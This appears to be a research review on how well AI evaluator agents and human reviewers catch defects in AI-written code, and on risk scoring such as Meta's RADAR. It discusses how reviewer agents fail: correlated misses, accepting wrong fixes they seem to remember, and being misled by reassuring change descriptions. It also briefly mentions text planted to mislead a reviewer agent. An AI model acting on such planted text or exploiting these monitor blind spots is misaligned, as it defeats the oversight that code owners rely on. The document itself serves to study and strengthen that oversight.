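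There is better evidence for raising an evaluator's effort than for giving it a harsher instruction. In the Django experiment, Opus found more wrong fixes at higher effort and raised no extra false alarms. In Yang's tests, raising the effort of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, from low to maximum increased its recall from about 36 to 57 per cent, but at 23 times the cost.

### Correlated errors

A second reviewer is useful only if it catches defects that the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each find 80 of 100 defects. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss about 4 of the same defects. If they always miss the same defects, both will miss the same 20, and the second review adds nothing. Their errors are correlated when they tend to miss the same defects.

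In Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, a fresh Claude session found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, which is more than either found alone but fewer than the roughly 96 expected if their misses had been unrelated.

One cause is shared training. Suppose a model has learned from many examples that a certain library function closes a session completely, when it actually leaves a copy behind. The model will write the web shop's code on this assumption, and a reviewer trained on the same examples won't notice the error. Another cause is that some defects are hard for any reviewer to find, for instance because the code doesn't contain the fact needed to spot them. Switching to another model can help with the first kind of defect but not the second, and Song's figures don't distinguish between the two.

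When Shen and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the text of Django bug reports, it reproduced 67 per cent of the new lines in the official fixes, so it had probably seen many of those fixes in training. When it appeared to rely on memory of them in a review, it accepted 34 of 48 wrong fixes (71 per cent), compared with 54 of 117 (46 per cent) in its other reviews. Remembering the official fix may make the model more likely to accept a wrong one that looks similar, although the remembered cases may simply have been harder.

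Repeating a review with the same model gave little new information. Opus repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews and reached the same verdict each time. Three Claude models, each at three effort settings, also reviewed three further fixes and accepted them in all 27 reviews. One fix was probably correct, but the other two contained faults that no model found at any setting.

Kim and colleagues' (2025) study of more than 350 models, which Song cites, also found that larger and more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. If that holds for code review as well as for multiple-choice questions, a second model will become a less independent check as both models improve.

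Experiments with several reviewers are consistent with this. Qiu and Gill found almost no difference on real changes between one reviewer (F1 score of 0.495) and two independent reviewers (0.503). The following table shows what Yang and colleagues found when they supplemented a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol. For the pooled reviews, another agent combined three independent reviews into one list.

| Set-up | Recall, bugs caught before merge | Recall, bugs found after merge | Cost per review |
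|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.50–2.03 |
| Three pooled reviews, same model | 68.0% | 53.6% | $5.14–7.48 |
| Three pooled reviews, different models | 66.8% | 52.8% | $5.57–6.91 |
| One review with the comprehensive prompt | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.36–1.81 |

Mixing models worked no better than repeating one model, and a better prompt for a single agent achieved more than either at a fraction of the price. The agent that combined the reviews may have discarded some correct findings, so the pooled figures may understate what the reviewers found.

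The results also depend on which model reviews which. In the programming-contest experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 made Claude's programs worse, but Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's programs and broke only 5. A weaker reviewer may do more harm than good if it can rewrite the code, or if the author follows its advice without checking.

### The influence of a reassuring description

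Authors usually describe what a change does when they submit it, and an evaluator may accept that description as fact. Yang and colleagues describe a task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, in which every model approved a faulty condition. The description and a comment in the code both stated the intended behaviour, but the code did not implement it. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the defective line as correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

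In the Selenium case, the reviewers all failed because they had read the same misleading statement. Adding more models would not have helped, but running the code might have. Coding agents write fluent descriptions of their own changes, so this problem could well become more common.

Yang's team also found that the odds of detecting a bug were about half as high in changes that claimed to fix another bug as in changes that added a feature. They suggest that an agent focuses on whether the promised fix is plausible and pays less attention to what else the change might break. This evidence consists of observations and a few cases, so it does not establish how much a description shifts the verdict. That would require reviewing the same change with and without the reassuring text. Shen and colleagues withheld the coding agents' messages from their reviewers and plan to test the effect of an author's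 note separately.

Until then, it makes sense for the evaluator to check each statement in the description. If the session-token change's author writes that logging out always ends the session, the evaluator should try to keep a session alive after a logout. *The End of Code Review* acknowledges that a change can also contain text written to mislead a reviewer agent.

### Why most alarms on routine changes may be wrong

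Even an accurate evaluator can produce mostly false alarms if few of the changes it reads are defective. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator finds 80 per cent of defective changes and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of sound ones. It reviews two groups of 1,000 changes, with 2 per cent defective in one and 15 per cent in the other.

| | 2% defective | 15% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes | 20 | 150 |
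| Sound changes | 980 | 850 |
| Correct alarms | 16 | 120 |
| False alarms | 98 | 85 |
| Missed defects | 4 | 30 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 14% | 59% |

The evaluator is equally accurate in both groups, but about six of every seven alarms in the first group are wrong. A lower false-alarm rate may not solve this. If the evaluator caught 55 per cent of defects and had a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent, as Opus 5.5 did on the Django fixes, the first group would produce about 11 correct alarms and 56 false ones.

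If a fault-seeking prompt raised recall to 90 per cent but doubled false alarms to 20 per cent of sound changes, the team would catch 2 more defects in the first group and receive 98 more false alarms, or 49 for each extra defect. In the second group, it would catch 15 more defects and receive 85 more false alarms, or fewer than 6 for each extra defect. The prompt could therefore suit changes that are likely to be defective but not routine ones.

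The harm a false alarm does depends on how the team responds to it. If the team sends every flagged change to human reviewers, they read 114 changes in the first group instead of 1,000, and one in seven is defective instead of one in fifty. This helps reviewers focus, provided they still take alarms seriously after a run of false ones. If the team instead sends flagged changes back to the coding agent for repair, the agent will try to fix 98 changes that had nothing wrong with them, and it may break some.

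For routine changes, then, a team should be wary of telling an evaluator to keep looking until it finds a fault. The team could instead use a neutral instruction, or count an objection only if the evaluator supports it with a failing test or a specific line of code. Fault-seeking review is easier to justify where defects are common or where, as with the session-token change, a single missed defect would do serious harm.

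## What does human review of AI-written code still contribute?

Evaluator agents still overlook some bugs that people find. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge. But human reviewers catch such bugs only if they read the change closely, and public records don't fully show how often that happens.

### How often people review agents' changes

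In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted the formal reviews and comments recorded on GitHub for 33,596 agent-written changes in projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. They found no recorded review for 61 per cent of the changes. Agents alone reviewed 23 per cent, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16 per cent. Agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments. Of the comments people wrote, 28 per cent were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test.

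These figures don't prove that nobody read the other changes. An open-source maintainer can read a change, try it out and merge it without writing anything. Duma and colleagues counted changes without comments as unreviewed because silent approval looks the same in the records as no review. A change could also be counted as reviewed when nobody read it, since a recorded approval doesn't show that the reviewer read the code.

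Human participation in review was similarly low for agent-written and human-written changes. In projects that received both, people took part in reviewing 30.1 per cent of the agent-written changes and 30.8 per cent of the human-written ones. But among reviewed changes, people worked without any agent on only 8 per cent of the agent-written ones, compared with 25 per cent of the human-written ones. The comparison does not allow for differences in the size or difficulty of the changes.

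The paper appeared in May 2026 but uses a collection of code changes first described in 2025, and review habits may have changed since then. Agarwal and colleagues found that, among merged changes, the share of agents' changes with no human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written changes, about 14 per cent, by early 2026. Projects that had at first merged agents' work without human review apparently began to treat it more like people's work.

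*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) provides more recent figures for open-source AI projects. It covers 2,135 codebases from 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes per quarter. It compares the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. A change counted as reviewed if someone other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

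| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, traces of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed by a person | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The last two rows were calculated by dividing their monthly totals, and they help explain the second row. Comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, mostly because changes got longer. Among changes with no trace of AI, the average length rose by about two-thirds, while comments per change fell by about a quarter. Some of the extra lines may be in automatically generated files that nobody would normally read, and agents may have raised some points before a person could. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention", and the figures don't support a stronger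 claim.

The lower review rate for AI-written changes is also less clear than it looks. The gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of changes, so a few busy projects with little review may account for it. Many of the changes in the "no trace" column probably also involved AI, because some tools leave no mark that researchers can detect.

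The table leaves out 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, typically with automation tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but 20 per cent in June 2026. In the projects that were active throughout, the rate was around 40 per cent. Bodkin and colleagues did not establish how much of this work came from AI.

### The limits of human reading

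Human review missed defects long before coding agents existed. *The End of Code Review* cites a 2013 study at Microsoft in which Bacchelli and Bird found that most review comments concerned style, small improvements and what the code was for. In 2015, Czerwonka and colleagues, also writing about Microsoft, concluded that reviews do not catch deep errors of logic. McIntosh and colleagues reported in 2014 that code in three open-source projects tended to have fewer defects after release if it had received more review, but this may be because careful teams both review more and write better code.

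Agents make review harder by giving reviewers more to read. In the articles and forum posts that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, programmers say that some reviewers with a heavy load skim to keep up, while others spend more of the day reviewing, get tired and then start to skim. One programmer found reading AI-written code for a few hours more draining than writing code for twice as long. These are opinions, often from early adopters or companies with a product to sell, so they suggest how a heavy load might make review shallower but not by how much.

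AI-written code can also look better than it is. It tends to be tidy and to follow common conventions, and many of the same programmers say this makes them less careful. The web shop's session-token change, for example, might have clear names and a helpful comment on every function, with no hint that it fails to handle a logout arriving during a renewal. Some reviewers compensate by distrusting AI-written code from the start and reading every line, which takes longer.

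Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. A 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of this bias. The experiment predates coding agents by almost three decades, so applying its findings to code review takes some extrapolation.

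Code review shows signs of a similar tendency. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that individual reviewers of agents' code approved more and commented less over time. The reviewers may have become complacent, or the agents may have improved. The finding does not necessarily conflict with the falling share of unreviewed merges, since projects can review more of their agents' changes while reviewers comment less on each one.

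A direct test would give reviewers agent-written changes with known defects, vary the length of the change and the reviewer's workload, and tell some reviewers that an agent had already approved the change. Comment counts and programmers' opinions don't show how many defects a tired reviewer misses in 600 lines, or whether an agent's approval makes that reviewer miss more.

### What reviewers say they do differently

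Reviewers report becoming more demanding. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78 per cent of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. A similar share said they had more to review since AI-written changes became common in their projects.

The survey asked respondents how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For low-risk cleanup, 86 per cent were likely to accept a person's change and 74 per cent an AI-written one. The gap was widest for refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, at 52 and 20 per cent. Tests may not reveal that a refactoring has altered some behaviour, so the reviewer has to trust the author more. For security-sensitive code, the figures were only 8 and 5 per cent. The question about AI-written changes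 always came second and mentioned human explanation, so AI authorship alone probably matters less than these gaps suggest.

Of the 200 respondents who described a specific change in their practice, 125 said they now check more actively, for example by running the code or examining the tests, instead of trusting how the code looks. Almost as many ask about the purpose of a code change, which parts AI wrote or who will maintain the code. About half of all respondents were more likely to postpone or skip a very large AI-written change that its author had not divided into clear parts.

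These answers can be accurate even though the number of comments on GitHub is falling. Bodkin and colleagues counted only comments attached to particular lines, and a reviewer who runs the program or sends back an oversized change may leave none. Rahman and colleagues also cite evidence of extra work. In Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Still, people who answer a survey about code review may be more conscientious than most, and they may describe their most careful reviews rather than their usual ones.

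### The case for ending mandatory human review

Martin Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology argues in *The End of Code Review* that, for most changes, a team might do better without human review if it is slow, tiring and often shallow.

He claims that agents can serve every goal of review at lower cost, and that human review of their code gives false assurance because reviewers approve changes that look correct and pass their tests. He also argues that human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for a useful response.

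Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural decisions and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. An agent's approval would be enough for everything else, including bug fixes and small new features. His proposal is closer to current practice at Meta and Vercel than its title suggests, although the changes agents could approve make up a large part of ordinary programming.

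He overstates parts of the argument. He cites the 2015 Microsoft paper to support the claim that reviewing agents' code becomes a formality, but the paper predates such code. He also describes agent reviews as instantaneous and deterministic, but Anthropic's review takes about 20 minutes, and in Song's experiment two sessions of the same model had only about half of their findings in common. The cost argument still holds, because an agent's review costs a few dollars, much less than an hour of a developer's time, but we don't yet know whether the agent's review does the same job.

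### Testing the case goal by goal

Monperrus's evidence on defects comes largely from tests in which agents fixed reported bugs and from studies that rated the quality of agents' review comments. Fixing a reported bug is a different task from noticing an unreported one. In a more relevant benchmark by Yang and colleagues, Opus 5 and the human reviewers each found some bugs that the other missed.

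*The End of Code Review* acknowledges that, without a controlled comparison on known defects, there is only indirect evidence about whether agents or people review code better. For routine changes, though, agents don't have to match people. If only a few changes in a thousand contain a defect that a person would catch and an agent would miss, having people read all thousand may take more work than fixing those few after the merge.

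The argument for taking work away from human reviewers is strongest for coding standards. Ordinary programs already check formatting, and agents can also check naming and documentation, so a team loses little by leaving these checks to software.

On security, Monperrus cites a comparison of AI agents and professionals at penetration testing, in which testers attack a running system with its owner's permission. Good results in such tests are encouraging, but they do not show how well an agent would spot a missing permission check when reading a proposed change.

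Sharing knowledge is harder to automate. An agent can explain every change, and Monperrus expects this to work better than the occasional remarks of a busy colleague. But people don't learn from explanations they don't read, and AI help can also get in the way of learning. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, without being significantly faster on average. These developers were writing code, not reviewing it, but a reviewer who relies on an agent's summary could miss the same kind of practice.

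Keeping people in code review does not guarantee that they teach each other. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 54 of the 195 people who gave substantive answers about communication said their comments on AI-written changes had become more like a checklist or less like mentoring. One said that reviews of AI-written code were purely transactional, whereas reviews of people's work explained things to help the author learn. A reviewer has less reason to explain a principle if the author will only paste the comment into an agent.

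Monperrus accepts that removing review would also remove informal conversations, and recommends pair programming, design discussions and mentoring to replace them. These take developers' time, so they would use up some of the hours the team saved by dropping review.

The remaining goal is awareness of what colleagues are doing. Monperrus lists it among the goals that agents can meet but offers no separate argument for it. An agent could send everyone a weekly summary of merged changes, which might reach more people than review does, since a typical change has only one or two reviewers. It is unknown whether people who read the summary would remember as much as someone who had to approve the code.

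### Knowledge of intent and of the live system

Monperrus also leaves human reviewers the changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given", which may be a large category. The web shop's session-token change is an example. A colleague in customer support may know that some people order from public library computers, where a longer session would expose their accounts to the next user.

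In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 74 of the 195 people who gave substantive answers about communication mentioned missing intent or context in AI-written changes. They could usually ask a human author why the code worked a certain way, but the person who submits an agent's change may not know. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this makes review slower and less effective, since a reviewer who doesn't know what a change is for has no standard to judge it by.

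Human reviewers can also contribute knowledge of the live system. Before the shop deletes the column of old delivery notes, someone has to know whether anything still reads it. A monthly warehouse report might read it from a separate codebase that the evaluator agent has never seen, and the person who set up the report might remember that. Survey respondents wanted this kind of evidence from outside the code: performance measurements, plans for undoing the change and confirmation from whoever is responsible for the affected part of the system.

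However, this advantage depends on what the team has written down and what the agent can access. An agent with the database's logs could find the monthly report, perhaps more reliably than a person who set it up three years ago. A colleague who has never worked on the warehouse system would know no more about it than the agent. Human review is most useful here if the team chooses someone with the missing knowledge and asks them a specific question.

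### Accountability

Monperrus compares an agent's approval to the automated tests that already block faulty releases without a named person answering for every result. He suggests that companies can govern both in the same way, and that an agent's logs leave a better record than informal comments do. The comparison is limited because a test applies a rule that a programmer wrote and colleagues can inspect, whereas an agent makes a new judgement about each change. Monperrus says that engineers and lawyers still need to work out who is responsible when an agent approves something harmful.

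Many reviewers want to know who will maintain an AI-written change before they start reading it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 42 per cent of respondents require evidence that a known person will maintain the change after the merge. Several said their communication with the author differed little if a trusted colleague took responsibility for the agent's work. A responsible author is therefore at least a partial substitute for scrutiny by a second person, although authors can overlook their own mistakes.

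Accountability is useful if it makes people check more carefully, as in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues. It does little good if the reviewer has 40 changes to approve by the end of the day. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person takes the blame for a system they could not understand or control. A company that requires a human signature on every change but allows no time for reading puts its reviewers in that position.

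### Shared understanding

When part of a system fails, somebody has to know it well enough to repair it. Programmers used to gain this knowledge by writing the code, and their colleagues gained some of it by reviewing the code. If one agent writes the code and another approves it, the team may not find out until a failure that nobody knows how the code works.

Agarwal and colleagues call the accumulated lack of understanding comprehension debt, and they describe how it could reinforce itself. A reviewer who skims today's change learns less about the codebase, so next month's change is harder to review and more tempting to skim. Reviewers who consider the purpose and design of a change may still accumulate this debt if nobody studies how the code works in detail. That is a concern for the developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues, because most of them said their reviewing had shifted toward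 higher-level questions. This cycle of skimming is a hypothesis drawn from what programmers say, and Agarwal and colleagues present it for others to test.

A developer facing an unfamiliar failure can also ask an agent to trace the fault and explain the code, which may be quicker than finding a colleague who reviewed it a year ago. The developer still needs to know enough to notice when the explanation is wrong.

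### Comprehension audits

People can maintain their understanding of the code by reading every change, but this takes a lot of time, and a record of reviews does not show whether it worked. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that understanding directly, through comprehension audits. They designed the audits for the companies that build the most advanced AI models, where AI already writes most of the code and a mistake could affect the next generation of models.

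An independent auditor chooses and studies a piece of work, such as a new component or an experiment, which may consist of hundreds of changes. The auditor then calls in the people responsible at short notice and questions them for perhaps 90 minutes. They may use tools to find and display the code, but must answer without an AI's help. They must explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made the main decisions, and at least one of them must be able to answer each important question. The auditor doesn't expect anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry fully can.

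The possible grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A failure stops the release of anything that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, a department can lose its authority to release software and have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals face no penalty, which should reduce the temptation to hide what they don't know. A team can appeal to a separate board.

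The paper illustrates the method with an invented case. A team has built a system, mostly with coding agents, that runs experiments and automatically promotes the best result. Every change passed its tests and received a review. The team leader explains the design well and says the ranking excludes any run that stops early. A colleague who is asked to show where this happens finds that the code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. The team fails the audit because an unfinished run could have won, and nobody knows whether one ever did.

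Auditors can examine only a sample of a company's projects. If a share *f* of all projects would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a quarter of projects would fail, 9 audits give at least a 90 per cent chance of finding one and 17 give at least 99 per cent. If only 5 per cent would fail, reaching those levels takes 45 and 90 audits. Random audits are therefore suited to detecting a widespread loss of understanding, but they could easily miss a single neglected component unless auditors also look for warning signs, such as a sharp rise in code with few comments.

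Audits also take a lot of time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours from the company's staff, not counting the auditors' introduction to the company. They leave adapting the audits to ordinary software for future research. A small team could apply the basic idea in less time. Every few months, the web shop's manager could ask the people responsible for logins to explain, without an agent, what happens when a renewal and a logout arrive together.

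The proposal is untested, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. Even if a trial showed that auditors grade consistently, it would not establish that teams that pass have fewer failures. Understanding a system also doesn't make it correct. In a second invented case, an engineer passes despite a flawed analysis because he can explain what he did and what he left unresolved. An audit also samples finished work, so it may come too late for a change such as the column deletion, which does its damage as soon as the shop deploys it.

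## How can the risk of a change be judged before it is reviewed?

To choose a reviewer for a change, a team has to estimate the risk before anyone has read the code. This is difficult because harmful changes are rare. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two in a thousand changes at Meta cause an outage.

### Six criteria

Some code is more likely to break when edited. Kamalı and colleagues suggest checking whether a file changes often, whether it has had many defects, and whether the edit affects error handling. The amount of editing is a poorer guide to risk than the code's structure and complexity. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise the changes behind incidents at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service. A model given only the volume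 of editing, such as the number of lines added and deleted, reached an F1 score of 0.565, compared with 0.809 for a model given measures of structure and complexity, such as how deeply the code's conditions are nested.

How far a failure spreads depends on how much other software relies on the changed code. Kamalı and colleagues give the example of changing a default timeout, the time a program waits for a reply before giving up. The edit may alter a single number, but it affects every module that uses the default.

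How easily a change can be undone is a separate matter. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports that developers at Meta can clear a high-risk warning by adding a plan for safe rollback, such as a switch that turns the new code off. A switch would reduce how long a fault in the web shop's session code lasted, but it could not restore the deleted delivery notes.

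A change that handles personal data, moves money or controls permissions needs a higher risk rating than its chance of failure suggests, because its failures tend to be irreversible. Test coverage lowers the risk only if the tests run the changed lines and check for the right result. Meta's review screen also shows comments on the author's test plan, and Liu and colleagues reproduce an example in which the plan was two characters long.

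The author agent's record is also useful, but a count of merged changes can make an agent look more reliable than it is. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers inspected 717 agent-written changes by hand and found that 15.4 per cent of the merged ones had needed explicit involvement from a reviewer. Some rejections may also result from a project's workflow rather than a fault in the code. A better record would include reverts, incidents and the corrections reviewers requested.

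A team shouldn't average its ratings on these criteria, because a low chance of failure doesn't make a change such as the shop's column deletion any easier to undo.

### Fixed rules on files and paths

The simplest way to apply the criteria is to write rules for specific parts of the codebase, such as requiring a person to approve every change in the login folder. Such a rule costs almost nothing to run, and everyone can predict which changes it will send to a person. For the web shop, one rule for login code and another for database migrations would send both dangerous changes to a person without using any AI.

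Meta holds back code changes during periods such as Black Friday to avoid outages. In these code freezes, it once blocked any change that touched a path experts had listed as risky. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) explains that Meta stopped using the list because it reflected the experts' perception of risk, needed constant manual updates, and blocked harmless changes, such as an edit to a comment in a listed file. A list also lets through dangerous code in unlisted folders.

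Rules work best where the decision doesn't depend on what the edit does. For example, if a law or contract requires a person to approve changes to certain code, that requirement applies however low the estimated risk is.

### A score trained on past incidents

Meta replaced the list with a score called Diff Risk Score. The early version was a logistic regression, a formula that weighs facts about a change and returns a probability. Engineers chose about a dozen facts from nearly 100 candidates. The chosen facts include the number of files edited, the complexity of those files, the author's experience, whether the code belongs to a critical service, and whether an edited file has caused an incident before.

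The formula doesn't account for what the edited lines do, so Abreu and colleagues tried language models that read the change itself, along with its title and test plan. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on past changes labeled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if not. A new change's risk score is the probability that the model assigns to a 1. Experts at Meta identify the change behind each incident, so the labels are more reliable than those in most research, which infers the faulty change from a later fix.

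The models trained on changes from January 2022 to early May 2023. The test used 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, and 305 of them caused incidents. The table shows the share of those incidents that came from the changes each model ranked as riskiest.

| Model | Riskiest 5% | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| Language model without fine-tuning on incidents | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
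| The same language model after fine-tuning | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

The fine-tuned model was clearly the best, but nearly all the changes it flagged were harmless. The tenth of changes it scored as riskiest contained about 18,100 changes and 129 incidents, or one incident for every 140 changes. That rate is high enough to justify a second look or a delay, but a developer whose change gets a high score can reasonably doubt that anything is wrong with it.

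The score was still useful during freezes. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that during one major event in 2024, the company merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact". By then, Meta had 19 uses for its risk tools, including choosing reviewers and tests.

Most teams could not train such a model, because the training data contained 1,981 incidents and a small web shop might have had ten. *DRS-OSS* (2025) offers an open-source risk score that runs on a single graphics processor with 20 gigabytes of memory. It is uncertain how well a score transfers to a new codebase. Abreu and colleagues applied their model to another organisation within Meta, where the tenth of changes it rated riskiest accounted for 39.4 per cent of incidents, compared with 26.3 per cent for the organisation's own regression model. But the two organisations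 share tools and an engineering culture.

### An AI model that reads the change

A team without a history of incidents can give a general-purpose model the change and a description of what counts as risky, and ask it to label the change's risk. Vercel's classifier works this way. Unlike a rule based on file paths, the model can tell an edited comment from an edited permission check.

Kurup and colleagues compared this approach with a trained model on 2,980 Prime Video changes, 149 of which had caused incidents. The trained model found 79 per cent of the risky changes, and 93 per cent of its warnings were correct, with about 9 false warnings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given each change, its description, the same measurements and six labelled examples. It found 78 per cent of the risky changes, but only 16 per cent of its warnings were correct, with more than 600 false warnings.

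Claude's warnings would be more useful for choosing which changes a person reads than for blocking deployments. Claude would have sent about a quarter of all changes to a person, so a team that now reads everything could still save most of its reading time. It would also have missed about as many risky changes as the trained model did. But if the warnings blocked deployments, the team would soon stop trusting them, because five out of six would be wrong.

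The result probably makes the trained model look better than it is. Kurup and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data takes a turn as the test set, so the model may have been trained on changes made after the ones it was tested on, which couldn't happen in daily use. Risky changes also made up 5 per cent of the sample, far more than at Meta, and warnings become less reliable as incidents become rarer. Newer general-purpose models may also do better than Sonnet 4.5.

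At Meta, fine-tuning a language model on incidents nearly doubled the share of incidents that fell in the tenth of changes it rated riskiest. This suggests that a model can be good at code in general but poor at predicting what tends to break at a particular company.

### How Meta combines rules, a score and an AI reader

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), described by Adams and colleagues in May 2026, uses all of these methods in sequence. A change must pass every check that applies to it, and it goes to a person if it fails any of them.

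RADAR first sorts changes by whether a person or an automated source wrote them, and then by the kind of automation. A codemod is a program that makes the same kind of edit throughout a codebase, such as replacing an outdated function. If its edits are fully determined in advance, people approve the codemod once and RADAR accepts its changes without examining each one. RADAR examines every change when a language model writes the edits, because they can vary.

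Other changes come from RACER, Meta's coding agent for routine maintenance. RACER works from runbooks, prepared instructions for one type of task, such as removing dead code. RADAR evaluates each runbook by its record over the past 60 days. The runbook must have caused no incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and produced enough merged changes to make the record reliable. RADAR can therefore treat two runbooks that make identical edits differently if one has a history of reverts.

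| Source | Risk score required by default | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed edits | None | People approve the codemod in advance |
| Codemod that uses a language model | Safest 20% | People vet its configuration |
| RACER runbook on an approved list | Safest 50% | Clean 60-day record, daily cap |
| Other RACER runbook | Safest 20% | Clean 60-day record, daily cap |
| Human author | Safest 5% | Suitable role and on-call duty |

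Meta writes these thresholds as P50, P20 and P5. The number is the percentage of changes that may pass, starting from the safest, so a lower number is stricter. People face the strictest limit, probably because a runbook does one narrow job again and again, while a person may submit anything.

RADAR then excludes changes to open-source code, code that requires additional reviews, and code under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on companies' financial reporting, from automated approval. Some runbooks are permanently barred because they have caused incidents or work in sensitive areas. RADAR also checks human-written changes against lists of forbidden phrases and file names. Meta found fixed rules like these too crude for freezes, but here they only have to mark where automation must stop.

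The next check is the risk score. Adams and colleagues say that it can, for example, catch 60 per cent of the changes that cause incidents by flagging 10 per cent of all changes. Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds, and one has relaxed the limit for automated changes so far that the score hardly filters them. That organisation relies on the review agent instead.

That agent reads the code and sorts each edit into categories. Signs that an edit is safe include dead-code removal, formatting, added tests and refactoring that leaves behaviour unchanged. Signs of risk include substantial structural changes, logic errors, slow code and security faults. For a change to qualify, the agent must find every edit safe and give a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk disqualifies the change. The confidence score is the model's own rating, so a score of 8 doesn't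 mean that such approvals are right 80 per cent of the time.

Daily caps of 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook limit how many changes a faulty runbook can make before anyone notices. After an automated change is approved, there is a delay during which a person can still reject it. This delay is a safeguard only if someone checks the queue, and few people will when there are thousands of changes a day.

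### The results at Meta

By the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and it was handling up to 25,000 a day. They report that these changes had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes.

Both rates count reverts and incidents against all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38 per cent it did not merge. A change that never merges can't cause an incident. If none of that 38 per cent merged by another route, the rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high. However, the comparison group may also contain unmerged changes.

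The more serious problem is selection bias. RADAR picks changes that are unlikely to fail, and the comparison group contains everything it rejected, so the ratios would look good even if its review had no effect.

The earlier test by Abreu and colleagues gives an idea of how large this effect can be. The fine-tuned model divided changes at Meta into a safer and a riskier half. The safer half had caused 11.5 per cent of the incidents and the riskier half 88.5 per cent, so the incident rate in the safer half was about one eighth of the rate in the riskier half. Better review did not cause this difference, because changes of every risk level had gone through Meta's usual process, which includes review by a colleague.

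RADAR selects more narrowly than that. Human-written changes must be in the safest 20th, runbooks need a spotless recent record, and the agent accepts only edits it judges safe. These filters could plausibly account for a ratio of one fiftieth. The difference between the two ratios also fits this explanation, because the risk score was trained to predict incidents, not reverts. Selecting by score should therefore lower the incident rate more than the revert rate.

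Adams and colleagues applied a statistical test to both ratios. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the results, but the test does not rule out selection effects. To measure what human review would have added, Meta would have had to assign eligible changes at random to RADAR alone or to RADAR and a human reviewer, which it did not do. Adams and colleagues report in a footnote that experts examined every incident and that "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". If this means that a reviewer would not have caught the faults, it is the paper's most direct evidence that little was lost by skipping human review. But the wording is unclear, and the experts were judging with hindsight.

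The results support a narrower claim, that Meta can identify hundreds of thousands of changes among which incidents are rare. That is valuable in itself for a company with a growing queue of unread changes.

### The looser threshold and the time saved

During the rollout, Meta relaxed a risk threshold from P25 to P50, which doubled the share of changes that could pass this check. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31 per cent of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that the looser threshold increased automation without making the system less safe.

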